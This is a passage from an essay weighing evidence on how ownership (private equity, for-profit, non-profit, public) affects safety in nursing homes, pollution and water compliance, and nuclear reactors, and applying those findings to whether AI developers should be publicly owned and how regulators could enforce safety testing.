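To get around this, Gupta and colleagues relied on most people choosing a nearby home. For each patient, they compared the distance to the nearest private-equity home with the distance to the nearest other home. Among patients for whom a private-equity home was relatively close, 24% went to one, compared with 4% of the rest. The two groups were almost identical in age, sex and health, so distance works a little like random assignment to different owners.

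With this method, going to a private-equity home raised the chance of death by 1.95 percentage points, or about 11% of the average. The standard error is 0.7 points, so the plausible range is about 0.6 to 3.3 points. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the analysis with purchase dates set three years too early, the effect almost vanished. The journal version, by Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), keeps the 11% estimate.

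They also found changes that could explain the deaths. Nursing assistants, who help patients move and stay clean, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes employed more registered nurses, whose work is more medical, and deaths rose proportionally less among the sickest patients than among healthier ones. Interest payments more than tripled.

The study assumes that living close to a private-equity home affects a patient's survival only by making that home a more likely choice, which nobody can prove. It also compares private equity with other for-profit owners, so it shows that some ways of seeking profit are more dangerous than others, but not that non-profit homes are safer than those run by ordinary companies.

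*Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality*, an Australian study, found that residents of for-profit homes in cities had a 13% higher risk of death than residents of non-profit homes (interval 9% to 18%). In the regions around the cities, the risk was 17% higher (interval 9% to 26%). The researchers adjusted for age, sex and existing illnesses, but wealth or frailty could influence both a family's choice of home and the resident's risk of death. The two groups did not differ significantly in emergency visits or unplanned hospital stays, which would be surprising if care was much worse in the for-profit homes.

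Older studies have mixed results. *Facility ownership and mortality among older adults residing in care homes* lists several that favour for-profit homes, including one from Rhode Island in which residents of for-profit homes were 58% less likely to die within six months. In Illinois, for-profit homes had 3% lower mortality, but the researchers counted only deaths inside the home and noted that for-profit homes more often sent dying residents to hospital.

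### Clean-air and drinking-water rules

Comparisons of government bodies with companies are less favorable to public ownership. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) examined 4,111 American power plants and hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, about 13% of which were public. They also examined 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013, about 89% of which were public.

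The table converts their statistical estimates into percentages. Each row compares public operators with otherwise similar private ones.

| Outcome | Public compared with private | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of breaking a clean-air rule | 15% higher | 0% to 32% higher |
| Odds of a serious clean-air violation | 28% higher | 12% to 47% higher |
| Number of health violations in drinking water | 62% higher | 25% to 109% higher |
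| Number of water monitoring violations | 73% higher | 40% to 115% higher |
| Odds of a fine after a clean-air violation | 26% lower | 12% to 38% lower |
| Odds of formal action after a water violation | 22% lower | 46% lower to 13% higher |

Konisky and Teodoro describe the gaps in violations as smaller, from 9% to 29%, because they measure the gaps against the average for all facilities, which a few bad performers raise. The largest gap is in monitoring violations, which are failures to test water often enough or to report the results on time.

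The evidence on punishment is weaker than the evidence on violations. Public operators were clearly less likely to pay a fine for air pollution, but they were just as likely to face some kind of penalty, such as a formal order. The gap in enforcement for drinking water could be due to chance.

Public operators may also have harder jobs, since governments often have to serve poor areas that no company wants. Konisky and Teodoro adjusted for local income, poverty and unemployment, but not for each operator's finances. When they widened the clean-air comparison from power plants and hospitals to every type of facility, public operators still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The study also doesn't measure how many people the violations harmed.

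### Nuclear reactors after a sale

American regulators used to set electricity prices, and the utilities that ran nuclear plants could expect to recover their costs. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that earned whatever the market paid. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold and those that were not. Hausman found that safety improved and the reactors generated more electricity after the sales, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

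The finding that emergency shutdowns fell after reactors were sold is in doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis after correcting what they considered errors in the method and data. The improvement became much smaller and less statistically significant, and when they left out 2008 and 2009, it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Hausman published a short reply, *Comment* (2019). A cautious reading is that selling the reactors did not make them noticeably less safe and may have made them somewhat safer.

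The comparison is also not between governments and companies, because an American "public utility" is often a private company that serves the public at regulated prices. The reactor sales changed both the rules under which owners earned money and the number of reactors a typical owner ran. Before the sales, most utilities owned only one or two reactors, according to Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*. A company that runs many reactors can apply what it learns at one to the rest, so any improvement could come from experience as much as from the profit motive.

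### Can customers see the danger?

For-profit owners did worst where customers could not easily judge the service. Nursing-home patients are often confused or very ill, and Gupta and colleagues cite research in which published quality ratings had little or no effect on which homes people chose. Government programmes provide about 75% of the average home's revenue, and quality fell mainly in the homes that relied most on Medicare. Cutting staff is profitable only if few customers leave because of it, and other research they cite finds that private equity raised nurse staffing where homes faced strong competition and cut it where they did not.

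Customers notice when an AI model is slow, makes mistakes or goes beyond its instructions, so companies have good reason to fix those faults. But customers have little reason to reward tests for catastrophic risks, because most of the victims would be other people.

By this reasoning, removing the profit motive would help most with dangers that customers don't see or suffer from. A developer with no owners to pay could keep a large testing team that brings in no sales, much as non-profit hospitals seem to keep more nurses. The percentages from hospitals and nursing homes make it plausible that cuts would fall on staff whose work customers overlook, but they don't show how much safer removing the profit motive would make an AI model.

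The nursing-home study also suggests a remedy short of public ownership. All the homes in it were for-profit, but the ones that private equity bought did worse than the others. An AI company with heavy debts for data centres and investors who want to sell within a few years would be in a similar position to those homes. Investors willing to wait longer might reduce the pressure on the company without changing its legal form.

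### Does an accident cost the operator money?

A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly sells no electricity. Hausman's 2011 draft records that people who favoured the reactor sales argued companies would work hard to avoid costly shutdowns. If safety did improve, this is a likely reason. But because emergency shutdowns lose a company money, their frequency is much weaker evidence of how the owner prepares for a meltdown that may never happen.

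A company can't lose more than it has, so the profit motive works poorly for very large accidents. Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the chance of an accident by r. The accident would do harm worth H, and the company has assets worth A. The precaution is worth taking for society if

c < r × H

but a company that cares only about its own money will take it only if

c < r × min(H, A)

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two amounts.

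Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, somewhat less than OpenAI's valuation in late 2026, and an accident would do $10 trillion of harm. A round of tests costs $300 million, including the delay, and lowers the chance of the accident by 1 in 10,000. The tests are worth $1 billion to society but only $100 million to the company, which can lose no more than its own value, so the company would skip them. If the harm were less than $1 trillion and the courts made the company pay for all of it, the tests would be worth the same to the company as to society.

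The law can widen the gap by limiting what an operator has to pay. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) examined safety incentives under the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the nuclear industry's liability for an accident and required plants to maintain cover, then about $660 million. Congress has since raised the amount. An owner in financial trouble also has less to lose from an accident, and Hausman (2014), in a summary for general readers, warned that some ageing plants might have trouble staying profitable.

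In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused work over threats that could also have driven away customers. A developer without customers would not have this reason to act quickly on ordinary failures, which may be the best early warnings of worse ones.

In exchange, a public developer might take fuller account of a catastrophe, because its owners' concern about harm isn't capped by the value of its assets. Whether it did would depend on the politicians in charge. Its managers would not pay for the damage themselves, and taxpayers would probably cover the cost of recovery, as they did at NASA after the Challenger disaster. Ministers also answer to their own voters, while a dangerous AI model could do most of its harm abroad, so they might undercount H for a different reason than a company would.

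### Will a regulator punish a government body?

Konisky and Teodoro attribute their results to the politics of one public body regulating another. A private utility can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while the manager of a public one has to persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes. A company that breaks the rules can lose customers and share value on top of the fine. When a public body is fined, the money comes from the public that the regulator is supposed to protect, and closing the body is rarely realistic. Their example is that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the US Navy out of business.

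Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of rulings over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption from Congress. Konisky and Teodoro didn't measure these political forces directly, so their results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

A state-run AI laboratory would have the same advantages. Fining it for skipping a required test would move money from one public account to another. Ministers who had promised voters a national AI model could change the law to protect it, or exempt it on national security grounds. The water utilities' record on monitoring is the most worrying comparison, because most knowledge of a new model's dangers comes from testing it.

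A donor-funded laboratory would not have this protection. A regulator could fine it or shut it down like any company, without embarrassing a minister. Weak enforcement therefore comes from state ownership and has little to do with the absence of profit. But donors have never paid for a laboratory that stayed at the frontier, and the governments that could pay for one are the owners that regulators find hardest to punish.

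A regulator can also delay an operator without fining it. American nuclear reactors need licences to be built or run, and Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, finds that licensing began to take longer around 1970, when regulatory requirements multiplied.

For government bodies that break the rules, Konisky and Teodoro suggest money to help them comply, tougher enforcement, or privatisation. Delay would probably be the most effective penalty for a public AI laboratory, because its managers and ministers care about launching on time and can't pass a delay on to the taxpayer as easily as a fine. A regulator could impose delays if it could block releases and answered to parliament instead of the ministry that paid for the laboratory. An international laboratory with CERN's legal immunity would need the power to block its releases written into its founding treaty, because no national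 regulator could fine or close it.
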